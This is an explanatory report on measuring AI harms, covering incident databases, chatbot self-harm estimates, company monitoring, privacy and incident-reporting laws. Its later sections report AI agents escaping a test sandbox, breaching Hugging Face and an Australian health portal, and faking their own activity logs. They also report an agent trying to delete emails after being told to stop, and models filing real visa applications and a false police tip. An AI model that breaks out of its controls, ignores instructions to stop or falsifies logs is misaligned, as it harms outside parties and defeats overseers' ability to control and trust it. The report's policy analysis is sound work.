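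An incident count is also a poor measure of the number of victims. A voice-cloning scam that took about $2,000 from a man in Indore counts as one incident, and so does a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* presents the database's counts as a yearly series, which readers can easily mistake for a trend in harm. The OECD says that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share doesn't show whether AI is becoming safer, because it compares incidents with other AI news instead of with how much AI is used.

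### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues tried to measure harm relative to use for one problem. They asked in how many conversations a year an American user sought support and the chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it.

A language model found two matching entries for 2024 in the AI Incident Database, both about individual suicides, and 12 for 2025. Of those 12, six described individual cases, three described safety tests and three described wider patterns. The model also estimated the number of harms behind each entry, and two of the entries on wider patterns raised the estimated 2025 total to between 10,014 and 110,025.

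The OECD's monitor produced eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and stories about broader patterns, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Duplicates build up partly because the monitor groups articles for only four days after an event, so a lawsuit months later can create a new entry about the same death.

Even the rise from two to six individual cases in the AI Incident Database could be due to chance. If both years had been equally dangerous, there would be about a one in seven chance that six or more of the eight cases fell in 2025.

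#### Estimating the number of conversations

The researchers then estimated the number of harmful conversations from public figures:

1. They took ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide, about 140 million in January 2024 and 850 million in December 2025, and assumed that 18% were in the United States.
2. They scaled this up to all chatbots using ChatGPT's share of web traffic, which fell from roughly three-quarters to 60%. This gave 34 million weekly American users at the start and 243 million at the end.
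3. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation each week, which is OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.
4. They multiplied the result by the share of undesired responses in OpenAI's own tests of its models. They put this at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

For a week in January 2024, the calculation is:

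34,000,000 × 0.0015 × 0.60 ≈ 31,000 conversations with an undesired response

Adding up each year gives these totals:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual cases in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 6 |
| Individual cases in the OECD's monitor | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with an undesired response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
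| Undesired share | 60% | 33% |

Exposure, meaning the number of conversations in which harm could occur, tripled because chatbots gained users. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that the share of users at risk stayed the same. Undesired responses grew by only about two-thirds, because OpenAI's newer models did better in the company's tests. The researchers therefore conclude that the risk per conversation fell by almost half while total harm rose. They call this combination "mitigating" and recommend continued monitoring, since a failure of the safeguards would now affect many more people.

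The total for 2025 was higher than for 2024, but the yearly totals do not show the sharp fall in the second half of 2025. On the same assumptions, undesired responses rose from about 31,000 a week in January 2024 to roughly 140,000 in July 2025, then fell to about 29,000 by December, when there were seven times as many users as at the start. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within a single period.

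#### How far to trust the estimate

The absolute numbers are very uncertain. OpenAI's percentages for undesired responses came from tests on "challenging" conversations, so applying them to every conversation about suicide probably overstates the harm. OpenAI published the 0.15% figure in October 2025, and the researchers applied it to two years and to every other company's chatbot. Their estimate of 243 million weekly users is about 70% of the entire American population, so they probably double-counted many people who use several chatbots.

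The database and the estimate also count different things. The individual cases in the database mostly involve a death or injury, while the estimate counts undesired responses, which may have no effect on the user. Dividing six cases by four million conversations therefore would not give a reporting rate.

The direction of the trend is more reliable than the totals because some errors cancel out. If the true share of users at risk were 0.3% in both years, both totals would double, but the risk per conversation would fall by the same amount. The risk would also have fallen if only ChatGPT had improved. For example, if other chatbots handled a third of the conversations in 2025 and still gave undesired responses 60% of the time, the total would be about 5 million, or 42% of conversations, compared with 60% in 2024.

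But the fall in risk depends entirely on OpenAI's grading of its own models. If newer models do worse in long private conversations than in tests, the improvement is smaller than it looks. The researchers allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates, both rough judgements. With those margins, the trend was "mitigating" in 58.6% of their simulations, "escalating" (meaning that risk per use had risen) in 9.8%, and unclassifiable in the remaining 31.6%.

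Conclusions about self-driving cars could be much more confident because American regulators require companies to report certain crashes. Reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million miles to 187 million. Crashes per million miles so fell from about nine to between five and six, and the model's estimated probability for "mitigating" was 91%. The public data on deepfake scams and AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial companies were too poor to support any conclusion.

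### Incidents involving children

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* combined three databases to study 1,331 incidents involving children. The OECD's monitor supplied 1,143 of the incidents, AIAAIC 141 and the AI Incident Database 47. The researchers classified each incident by the main harm to the child and by the failure most directly responsible.

The most common harms were to children's dignity and identity (475 incidents) and to their mental health (409). Sexualised depictions and sexual exploitation together accounted for 447 incidents, a third of the total. In one case, pupils at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make fake nudes of their classmates from ordinary photographs.

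The researchers attributed 779 incidents to how people and organisations deployed or governed a system, 297 to misuse and 59 to data handling. Only 196 were mainly technical failures of the AI. Snap, for example, put a chatbot into an app popular with teenagers, where it discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Better tests of the underlying model might not prevent such cases, because an answer that is acceptable for an adult may be wrong for a child.

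This breakdown is provisional. When the researchers independently classified the failures in a sample of incidents, their agreement was 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, below the usual threshold of 0.80 for firm conclusions. They removed duplicates, but one product can still generate many entries, and 86% of the incidents came from the OECD's monitor, which often lists the same case repeatedly.

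The ranking of harms is an even less reliable guide to what children experience. According to the study, emotional dependence, subtle persuasion and lasting emotional problems are probably under-counted because they develop in private and "rarely generate a discrete reportable event". One case in the study is a 14-year-old who formed a relationship with a Character.AI chatbot over several months and then died by suicide. His death brought the relationship to public attention. A teenager who becomes just as dependent on a chatbot and survives may never appear in any database.

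Incident databases also lack children's own accounts. A journalist or lawyer can describe a fake image or an arrest fairly well from the outside, but may know little about what months of conversation with a chatbot felt like to a child. Surveys and interviews could supply some of this evidence, including from children whose experience would never make the news.

### What the databases have achieved

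The databases have given researchers and regulators a common vocabulary. The OECD published definitions of AI incidents and hazards in 2024 and has since developed a common reporting framework. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, says his group helped lay the foundations for that framework, and that it led the standards bodies ETSI and ISO to begin work on incident standards.

They can also provide early warning, since a single well-documented case is enough to show that a new kind of harm is possible. For example, the AI Incident Database lists a February 2026 case in which an agent called OpenClaw reportedly tried to delete the emails of a director at Meta who had told it to stop. But the database added the case only between May and July, so anyone relying on it alone would have had little or no notice before an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health website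 in June.

The records also inform debate about policy. *The Guardian* used the AI Incident Database's analysis to report that deepfake fraud had reached an "industrial scale". *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* uses the OECD's data to track coverage of 14 themes, including child safety and cyberattacks. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* describes a project that uses language models to sort the AI Incident Database's reports into standard categories for policymakers and researchers. These are good uses of the data as long as readers remember that a harm can continue after the news stops covering it.

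### Why companies do not share their incidents

McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would build their own collections and share them. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), he writes that eight years after he began the work, this has not happened as he hoped, and he mainly blames legal liability. A company that writes a frank account of how its product hurt someone may have to hand that account to the victim's lawyers. McGregor cites a March 2026 jury verdict that found Meta and Google liable in a social media addiction case, with roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. Companies do keep complaints, bug reports and records of model flaws, which serve some of the same purposes, but they avoid describing them as records of harm.

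Governments have long collected information about security flaws, which most companies accept as useful to everyone. Powerful companies have more reason to resist the collection of evidence of harm, because it could expose them to lawsuits. McGregor therefore recommends that governments begin with AI security incidents and expand later. This may be realistic, but it would leave cases like the rejected job applicant and the dependent teenager until later, because neither involves a security breach.

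For companies, he recommends collecting incidents internally and having lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. That could keep a company from repeating its mistakes, but its competitors and the public would still not know what had gone wrong. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) suggests an anonymous channel through which engineers and whistleblowers could share details without fear of retaliation. Editors would then need a way to check the accounts without exposing the people who sent them.

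A useful shared record would need detailed, honest accounts of what caused each incident, which McGregor says companies are reluctant to write. It would also need usage figures, which no collection of incidents can provide. Replacing the assumptions in the self-harm estimate with data would require each chatbot company to publish how many conversations involved suicide or self-harm each month and how often each version of its model responded badly. As of May 2026, Google had not published even the share of Gemini users who had such conversations.

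## Monitoring by AI companies

A chatbot company can look for harms without waiting for complaints, because the conversations pass through its servers. It can count how many users mentioned suicide last week, or compare the salaries its model suggests to men and women, even if none of those users noticed a problem. An investigator would need about 3,120 records to detect the bias in the hypothetical hiring model, and a popular chatbot produces far more conversations than that every minute.

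### Classifiers, reviewers and Clio

AI companies screen conversations as they happen mostly with classifiers, models that sort text into categories such as "threat of violence" or "harmless". A classifier typically gives each message or answer a score, and the company sets the threshold at which the system acts. The chatbot may then refuse the request or show the number of a crisis line, or the system may send the conversation for a slower check. A lower threshold catches more dangerous conversations but also flags more harmless ones, such as those about crime fiction or history homework.

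People review some of what the software flags. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, a small team reviews conversations in which a user seems to be planning to harm others, and it can ban accounts. If the team finds an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else, OpenAI may tell the police. The company said it was not referring self-harm cases to them, out of respect for users' privacy.

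Classifiers find only the kinds of problem that somebody has already defined. To look for others, companies analyse conversations in bulk. Anthropic's system for this is called Clio, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such systems, describes its main stages:

1. A language model reads each conversation and writes a short description of one aspect of it, such as what the user asked for. Its instructions are to leave out names and other identifying details.
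2. Software groups similar descriptions into clusters.
3. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or users, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations.
4. A model summarises each remaining cluster.
5. A model grades each summary for privacy from 1 (it contains names or locations) to 5 (only general details).

An analyst using Clio might learn that several thousand people asked how to stop taking an antidepressant, a topic nobody had thought to build a classifier for, but not whether the answers were right. Clio can also miss rare problems, because its privacy rule removes clusters below a minimum size. If a chatbot gave 40 people dangerous advice about the same uncommon drug, a minimum of 50 conversations would keep those exchanges out of the results, unless the software had put them in a larger cluster about medicines in general.

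### What EU law requires after release

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime. Developers must follow a written plan and use the data to check that the system still complies with the Act. Deployers can supply some of the data, which helps with hiring software because the employer sees the applicants and the developer may not.

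The duty depends on the postponed high-risk rules, which will apply from 2027 to uses such as hiring and from 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Until then, the company that makes the rejected applicant's screening software does not need a monitoring plan under the Act. Most general-purpose chatbots will not need one even after the rules apply, because the Act does not normally class them as high-risk.

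Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Companies can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025. Those that sign its safety chapter commit to monitoring their models after release. Suggested methods include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, and log analysis that protects privacy.

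The chapter is about very large-scale risks, such as help with biological weapons or the loss of control over a model. A company could follow it without ever checking whether its chatbot suggests lower salaries to women.

### What companies found without complaints

In 2024 Anthropic reported that Clio had helped it find a network of automated accounts producing spam to manipulate search results. No single conversation broke the company's rules, so a classifier that checked conversations one at a time would have flagged none of them. The spammers had no reason to complain, and people who came across the spam could not have known which chatbot wrote it. The study of disempowerment in Claude conversations likewise found risks in exchanges that users had rated highly.

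The best-known result of monitoring is OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations that include "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent" (*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). Mengesha and colleagues used this figure in their self-harm estimate. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* puts this at 1.2 million people, based on roughly 800 million weekly users. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some people belong to more than one of these groups.

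By comparison, the FTC received 93 complaints about ChatGPT in about a year. Dividing 93 by 1.2 million would not give a reporting rate, because the 1.2 million are people at risk, whom ChatGPT may have helped, harmed or not affected. But a regulator with only the complaints could not have guessed that so many people discussed suicide with a chatbot.

OpenAI published much less about how ChatGPT answered them. It estimated that recent changes had cut by 65% the rate of responses that fell short of its standards, but did not give the original rate. The rate could have fallen from 20% to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%. In tests on deliberately difficult conversations, the new model met OpenAI's standards 91% of the time and the previous one 77%, but those scores do not represent normal use. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how many of the 1.2 million received a bad answer.

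### How the estimate depends on the classifier

The 0.15% is also less certain than a direct count, because software identified the conversations. OpenAI says it has to trade off precision (the share of flagged conversations that really are unsafe) against recall (the share of unsafe conversations that are flagged), and must accept some false alarms to get useful recall. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A test that wrongly flags only 0.1% of healthy people would still flag about ten of them for every person with the disease.

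OpenAI did not publish its precision or recall, or explain whether it had corrected the estimate for errors. If it had simply counted the users whom its software flagged, very different situations could produce the same total. Here are two, with invented error rates:

| | Many false alarms | Many misses |
|---|---|---|
| Users who express suicidal intent | 800,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 640,000 (80%) | 1,200,000 (60%) |
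| Wrongly flagged | 560,000 | 0 |
| Total flagged | 1,200,000 | 1,200,000 |

In the first column, the classifier wrongly flags only 0.07% of the other 799 million users. That would be impressive, yet almost half of the people it flagged would be in no danger.

The 0.15% also covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, so it leaves out users who hint at them. Even clinicians disagree about these conversations, and they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time when judging whether ChatGPT's replies on mental health were acceptable. OpenAI says its estimates may change materially as its methods improve, and that later measurements may not be comparable. If the company reported 0.10% next year, readers could not tell whether fewer users were suicidal or the software was applying a narrower definition.

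### Faults that monitors missed

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's internal records from June 2020 to February 2024. People, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. The monitors also had a higher false alarm rate for generative AI (11.0%) than for other services (3.8%). Human reports of generative AI incidents were wrong less often (6.6%).

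Sidhu and colleagues treat the 38.3% as evidence of systematic gaps in automated monitoring. It is good evidence of those gaps but weak evidence about ordinary users, since the people who reported incidents included Microsoft's own engineers as well as customers. Most of the incidents were also not harms. In a sample of severe ones, about half involved slow or unavailable services, and 35.7% were failed deployments. Only 14.5% involved bad output or faulty content filters, and Chen and colleagues note that users often had to report those.

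Some of the gap probably arose because the services were new. Almost half were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software. Monitoring may well have improved since early 2024. But the 38.3% is a share of the incidents in Microsoft's records, which exclude faults that neither the monitors nor any person noticed, so the monitors' true miss rate could be higher.

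AI companies can more easily build a monitor for a server that stops responding than for a subtly wrong answer, because the server produces an error code and the wrong answer looks like any other text. A classifier that could reliably recognise mistaken medical advice would need to be more accurate about medicine than the chatbot, and the company could then use it to correct the chatbot.

Many harms also happen outside the conversation. A company can see that its chatbot recommended a dose, but not whether the user took it. If an employer builds a hiring tool on a developer's model, the developer may see thousands of requests to score CVs without learning who got an interview. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the signs of an incident may be scattered among the developer, a cloud provider and companies that build on the model, so none of them sees the whole event. When people run an openly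 available model on their own computers, the developer cannot see how they use it.

More alerts do not necessarily solve this, because somebody has to check them. If each reviewer can check 100 conversations a day, a classifier that flags 50,000 a day requires 500 reviewers. A company with 50 reviewers would have to raise the classifier's threshold or leave most alerts unread.

### Monitoring reads private conversations

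The most serious objection to monitoring is that it recreates the problem privacy law was meant to address. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts. They agree to monitoring by accepting terms that few of them read, and a company that keeps conversations for safety might later use them for other purposes. A user who knows that software scans for signs of suicidal intent may also avoid mentioning it, and so miss any help the chatbot could have offered.

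Aggregation reduces the privacy risk because analysts who use Clio can read about clusters without opening individual conversations. But *Clio* (2024), Anthropic's paper on the system, acknowledges that identifying details could get past several checks, especially if the checks fail in the same way. If three checks each miss 5% of such details and their failures are independent, only one detail in 8,000 gets past all three (0.05³). If all three miss the same kinds of details, such as unusual nicknames, as many as one in 20 could get through. Anthropic says it regularly audits these protections.

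The paper also raises the possibility of harm to groups. A summary that revealed how many people in a small religious community had asked about abortion could hurt that community without naming anyone. An attacker might also get around the minimum cluster size by filling a cluster with fake conversations that resemble the target's. Counting users as well as conversations makes this harder but would not stop someone with many accounts. The attacker would also need to see the summaries, so publishing them in detail is riskier than keeping them inside the company.

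None of this protects users from the company itself, which still has the original conversations. A court could order it to hand them over, and a hacker could steal them.

On-device methods can offer stronger protection because the text does not have to leave the user's phone. A classifier on the phone could check the conversation and send the company only a yes or a no, with some deliberate noise. For instance, half of all phones might send the true answer while the others send yes or no at random. A yes from any one person would then prove very little, but the company could still estimate the true share:

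share of yes answers = 0.5 × true share + 0.25

If 0.15% of users showed signs of suicidal planning, 25.075% of phones would send a "yes". With 800 million phones, the estimate would be accurate, with a random error of about ±0.006 percentage points. With one million, the error would be about ±0.17 points, which is larger than the 0.15% being measured. This kind of privacy therefore works less well the fewer users a company has and the rarer the problem is.

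The bigger obstacle is that most chatbots run on the company's servers, which must receive the user's messages to answer them. On-device monitoring fully protects the conversation only if the model also runs on the device.

Both methods also stop the company from helping a particular person. The company can use statistics to learn that a model responds badly to suicidal users and then retrain it, and it rarely needs to know who those users are. But software can't interrupt a conversation without examining it, and nobody can warn the police about a user without identifying them. A reasonable rule would be to use aggregated data to learn what goes wrong and to let people read identifiable conversations only when there are signs of serious danger. The company would still decide what counts as serious.

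### Tumbler Ridge and the decision not to tell the police

On 10 February 2026, a shooter killed eight people, including five students, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company's automated system had detected the shooter's account in June 2025, eight months before the attack. Human reviewers examined the account and OpenAI banned it, but the company did not tell the police because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". According to CIPPIC, a public-interest law clinic, some employees urged the company to alert Canadian police during an internal debate.

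In this case, monitoring detected a problem that no user would have reported, because the only user in the conversation was the person planning violence. The information then stayed inside the company.

The ban did not keep the shooter off ChatGPT either. OpenAI had a system for finding banned users who return, but the company discovered the shooter's second account only after the shooter's name became public. It then shared that account with the police. Nobody can know whether a warning in June would have prevented the attack the following February.

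OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. O'Leary wrote that reviewers no longer expect a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, and that the company would now refer the June account to the police. It also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems.

A lower threshold can lead companies to report many innocent people to the police. In a hypothetical example, 800 out of 800 million weekly users are planning a serious attack, and a classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others. Reviewers would receive 720 real cases and about 80,000 false alarms. Even if they recognised every real case and dismissed 99% of the false alarms, they would report 800 innocent people to the police every week, more than the 720 dangerous ones. Some would be novelists,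 and others would be people in distress for whom a visit from armed officers could be dangerous.

That argument supports careful review, but it doesn't justify letting a company set its reporting threshold in secret. CIPPIC objects that companies decide for themselves whether to report and face no enforceable consequences when they get it wrong. After meeting OpenAI, AI minister Evan Solomon wrote that a company's internal review alone was not enough in matters of public safety, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*.

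#### The Canadian bill and the lawsuits

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in June 2026. It had not become law by late September, according to The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026). The first-reading text from the Parliament of Canada would require a chatbot to immediately break off the conversation if a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to seriously hurt someone, and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. Errors in the company's classifier would cause the chatbot to miss crises or interrupt users needlessly.

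Canada's Bill C-34 would not require chatbot companies to contact the police. They would have to disclose the criteria, "if any", they use to decide when to do so, and how many times they did. A company with no criteria could comply by saying so. GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms* explains that a new Digital Safety Commission could issue guidance on when to contact the police. According to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026), these measures may take years to come into force.

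Courts may reach the question earlier. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, alleging among other things that the company was negligent not to warn the police. Sharma's *B.C. sues OpenAI* (2026) explains that the claim starts from a 1976 California ruling on a psychotherapist's duty, and that no court has applied such a duty to an AI company. A therapist knows the patient, whereas OpenAI's reviewers had only text. But the reviewers had many more cases to learn from and could ask for advice.

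### Transparency reports and outside access

While the AI Act was still a draft, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor proposed in a piece for the Knight First Amendment Institute that AI companies publish transparency reports, as social media companies do. For each kind of harmful output, companies would define the harm, explain how they detect it and state how often it occurred. They would also describe their safeguards and how well they work. For openly available models, the services that host them would be responsible for reporting.

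Narayanan and Kapoor argue that monitoring is affordable because a company can estimate how often a problem occurs by checking a sample of users. If it checked 100,000 randomly chosen users for a week and 0.15% showed signs of suicidal planning, it would find about 150, and chance could make the estimate about 16% too high or too low. A problem that affected one user in 100,000 would need a far larger sample. Software can do much of the sorting, for example by picking out conversations about medicine, but a doctor would have to judge whether the advice was wrong.

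Bill C-34 would similarly require chatbot companies to publish safety plans that include their risk assessments, the effectiveness of their safeguards, summaries of their research on harm, and the number of user reports about each type of harmful content or behaviour. Companies could omit trade secrets and confidential technical information from the public version.

A company that measures its own harms can report fewer of them by looking less carefully. If its classifier caught 80% of harmful answers one year and 40% the next, the reported total would halve although nothing had improved. This could also happen by accident when a company replaced its classifier. Publishing precision and recall beside each figure would help readers interpret it, but they would still have to trust the company's tests.

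Independent checks require access to companies' data, which the Canadian commission could accredit researchers to use, subject to conditions on confidentiality and personal information. But the inventory of data that companies must submit leaves out the conversations. If researchers' access is equally limited, they may be able to check a company's arithmetic but not whether its classifier labelled conversations correctly.

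Even regulators can struggle to get records. In February 2026, British Columbia's privacy office asked OpenAI about its policies and its dealings with the Tumbler Ridge shooter. The company did not comply. The office opened an investigation in June and ordered OpenAI to produce the documents in September. *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that OpenAI was challenging the order in court by the end of October. The province's attorney general also said the company had refused to share the shooter's chat history with the government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*).

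An outside body could test a company's monitoring without reading any real user's conversations. It could write several hundred test conversations, some with signs of danger and some without, send them through ordinary accounts, and require the company to disclose which ones its monitors had flagged. This would measure misses and false alarms directly, much as the New York Comptroller's test calls measured how many complaints reached the right office. The testers would have to vary the conversations and keep them secret so the company could not tune its software to recognise them.

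## Mandatory incident reporting

A company whose monitoring finds a serious problem can keep it to itself unless a law requires disclosure. Apart from China's rules, the main reporting laws for advanced AI are two articles of the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

### What developers must report

| | EU, Article 73 | EU, Article 55 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
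|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies | Probably from December 2027 | Since August 2025 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Who reports | Developers of high-risk systems | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Developers of such models with revenue above $500 million |
| Event | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law | "Serious incidents", as under Article 73 | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | Essentially the same four |
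| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread breaches | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Who receives it | National authority, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | State emergency office; for the 24-hour duty, the police or another suitable authority | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
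| What is published | No duty to publish | No duty to publish | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | Yearly report by the office |

California's reporting trigger is much narrower than the EU's, where one death can be enough. Two of California's four categories require a death or injury. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the definitions at Counsel Stack limit to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A teenager's suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would probably not qualify.

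New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A first violation can cost a developer up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million. California's cap is $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois has a similar law with a 72-hour reporting deadline, which, like New York's law, is due to take effect at the start of 2027.

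It is harder to establish when Article 73 takes effect. In 2025 the European Commission said the reporting duty would apply from August 2026. The amendments adopted this summer postponed the high-risk rules in Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 73 is in a later chapter, so read literally, it may already apply. But the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so the duty probably has little practical effect until December 2027. Even then, Orrick notes, the high-risk requirements will cover older systems only if somebody substantially modifies them. The vendor of the rejected applicant's screening software could therefore avoid the requirements for years by leaving the product largely unchanged.

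### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No ordinary ChatGPT user could have noticed the break-in. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. Hugging Face could notice the harm, which is the first stage of reporting, but needed OpenAI to establish whose agents had caused it.

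California's law, SB 53, did not require OpenAI to report the breach. A state official told a legislative hearing in August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

The fourth category, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, was the closest match, because outside investigators found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The statute excludes only tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking ability, though KQED writes that the law excludes this kind of evaluation. Even if the exclusion did not apply, the state would have had to find that the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The official answer may be right, but the statute's wording leaves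 more room for argument than that answer suggests.

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the breach, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the breach reportable but warn that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, think the definition of a serious incident arguably doesn't cover it, since nobody died and the agents disrupted no critical infrastructure. The Commission has said serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding.

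The AI Office found OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes as the first test of enforcement of the EU's AI rules. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office is also investigating Anthropic. In a separate case, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent no formal report about the "RubyGems" security incident, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). A regulator that already knows about an event can therefore use a reporting duty to demand an account of it, if the duty clearly covers the event.

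An OpenAI agent breached a Medicare statistics portal in June, but Australia did not learn of it until September. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI has apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Even a broader Californian reporting trigger might not have helped Australia, because none of the four duties in the table requires a developer to notify an organisation breached by its agent.

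A short reporting deadline can achieve little by itself when a developer is slow to detect incidents. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website in May and August, when it was supposed to fill in a practice form. The department processed none of them. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, which Anthropic detected in late September and reported to the police in early October. Most of that delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, so better monitoring could have shortened it by weeks. A 24-hour deadline that started at discovery would have shortened it by days.

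GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara, says the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the companies their agents had breached, a list that does not include mandatory reports. Voluntary disclosure also makes companies hard to compare, because one that looks for incidents and publishes them appears more dangerous than one that does neither. Google waited nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

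California has not yet closed the gap. In August, OpenAI asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom instead ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety rules, reviving parts of a stricter bill he had vetoed in 2024 (LAist, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still described the definition of a critical safety incident as narrow and knew of no agent breakout that had clearly met it. The state's first yearly summary may therefore include few incidents.

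### The US federal process

The US government began building its own reporting process in October 2026. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a way for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. At the end of November, no federal law clearly required companies to report agent breakouts, so it was unclear whether the disclosure demand was legally binding.

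A day after Michael's appointment, the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary guidance for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. As Hoefer explains, a "control incident" under the guidance happens when an agent defeats safeguards meant to restrict its task or keep people in charge by doing something significant that nobody told it to do. An incident can count even if it affects nobody outside the company. The visa applications seem to fit this definition, although they fell far below California's threshold.

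The guidance also covers near misses, which are events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. It calls on companies to preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. An attacker tricking an agent into misbehaving does not count as a control incident, though it may still belong in the process Michael is designing. The guidance would not help the rejected job applicant, because a hiring model that marks down gaps in a CV is doing what its operator set it up to do.

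### Crash reports for automated vehicles

Since 2021 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance. A crash can qualify if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The company does not have to decide whether the system caused the crash, which avoids much of the difficulty of establishing cause in complaints about AI.

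NHTSA's first data release, in June 2022, contained 392 crashes involving driver assistance. Tesla accounted for 273 of them, about 70%, and Honda for 90. Tesla's cars sent crash data to the company automatically, while other manufacturers relied more on customers to report crashes. The totals therefore partly reflected how well each manufacturer could detect its own crashes, and NHTSA warned against using them to compare safety. Mandatory reporting can have the same weaknesses as user reporting if companies depend on users to learn of incidents.

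The reports have been more useful for fully automated vehicles. Mengesha and colleagues combined them with estimates of the distance driven and concluded with some confidence that crashes per mile had fallen.

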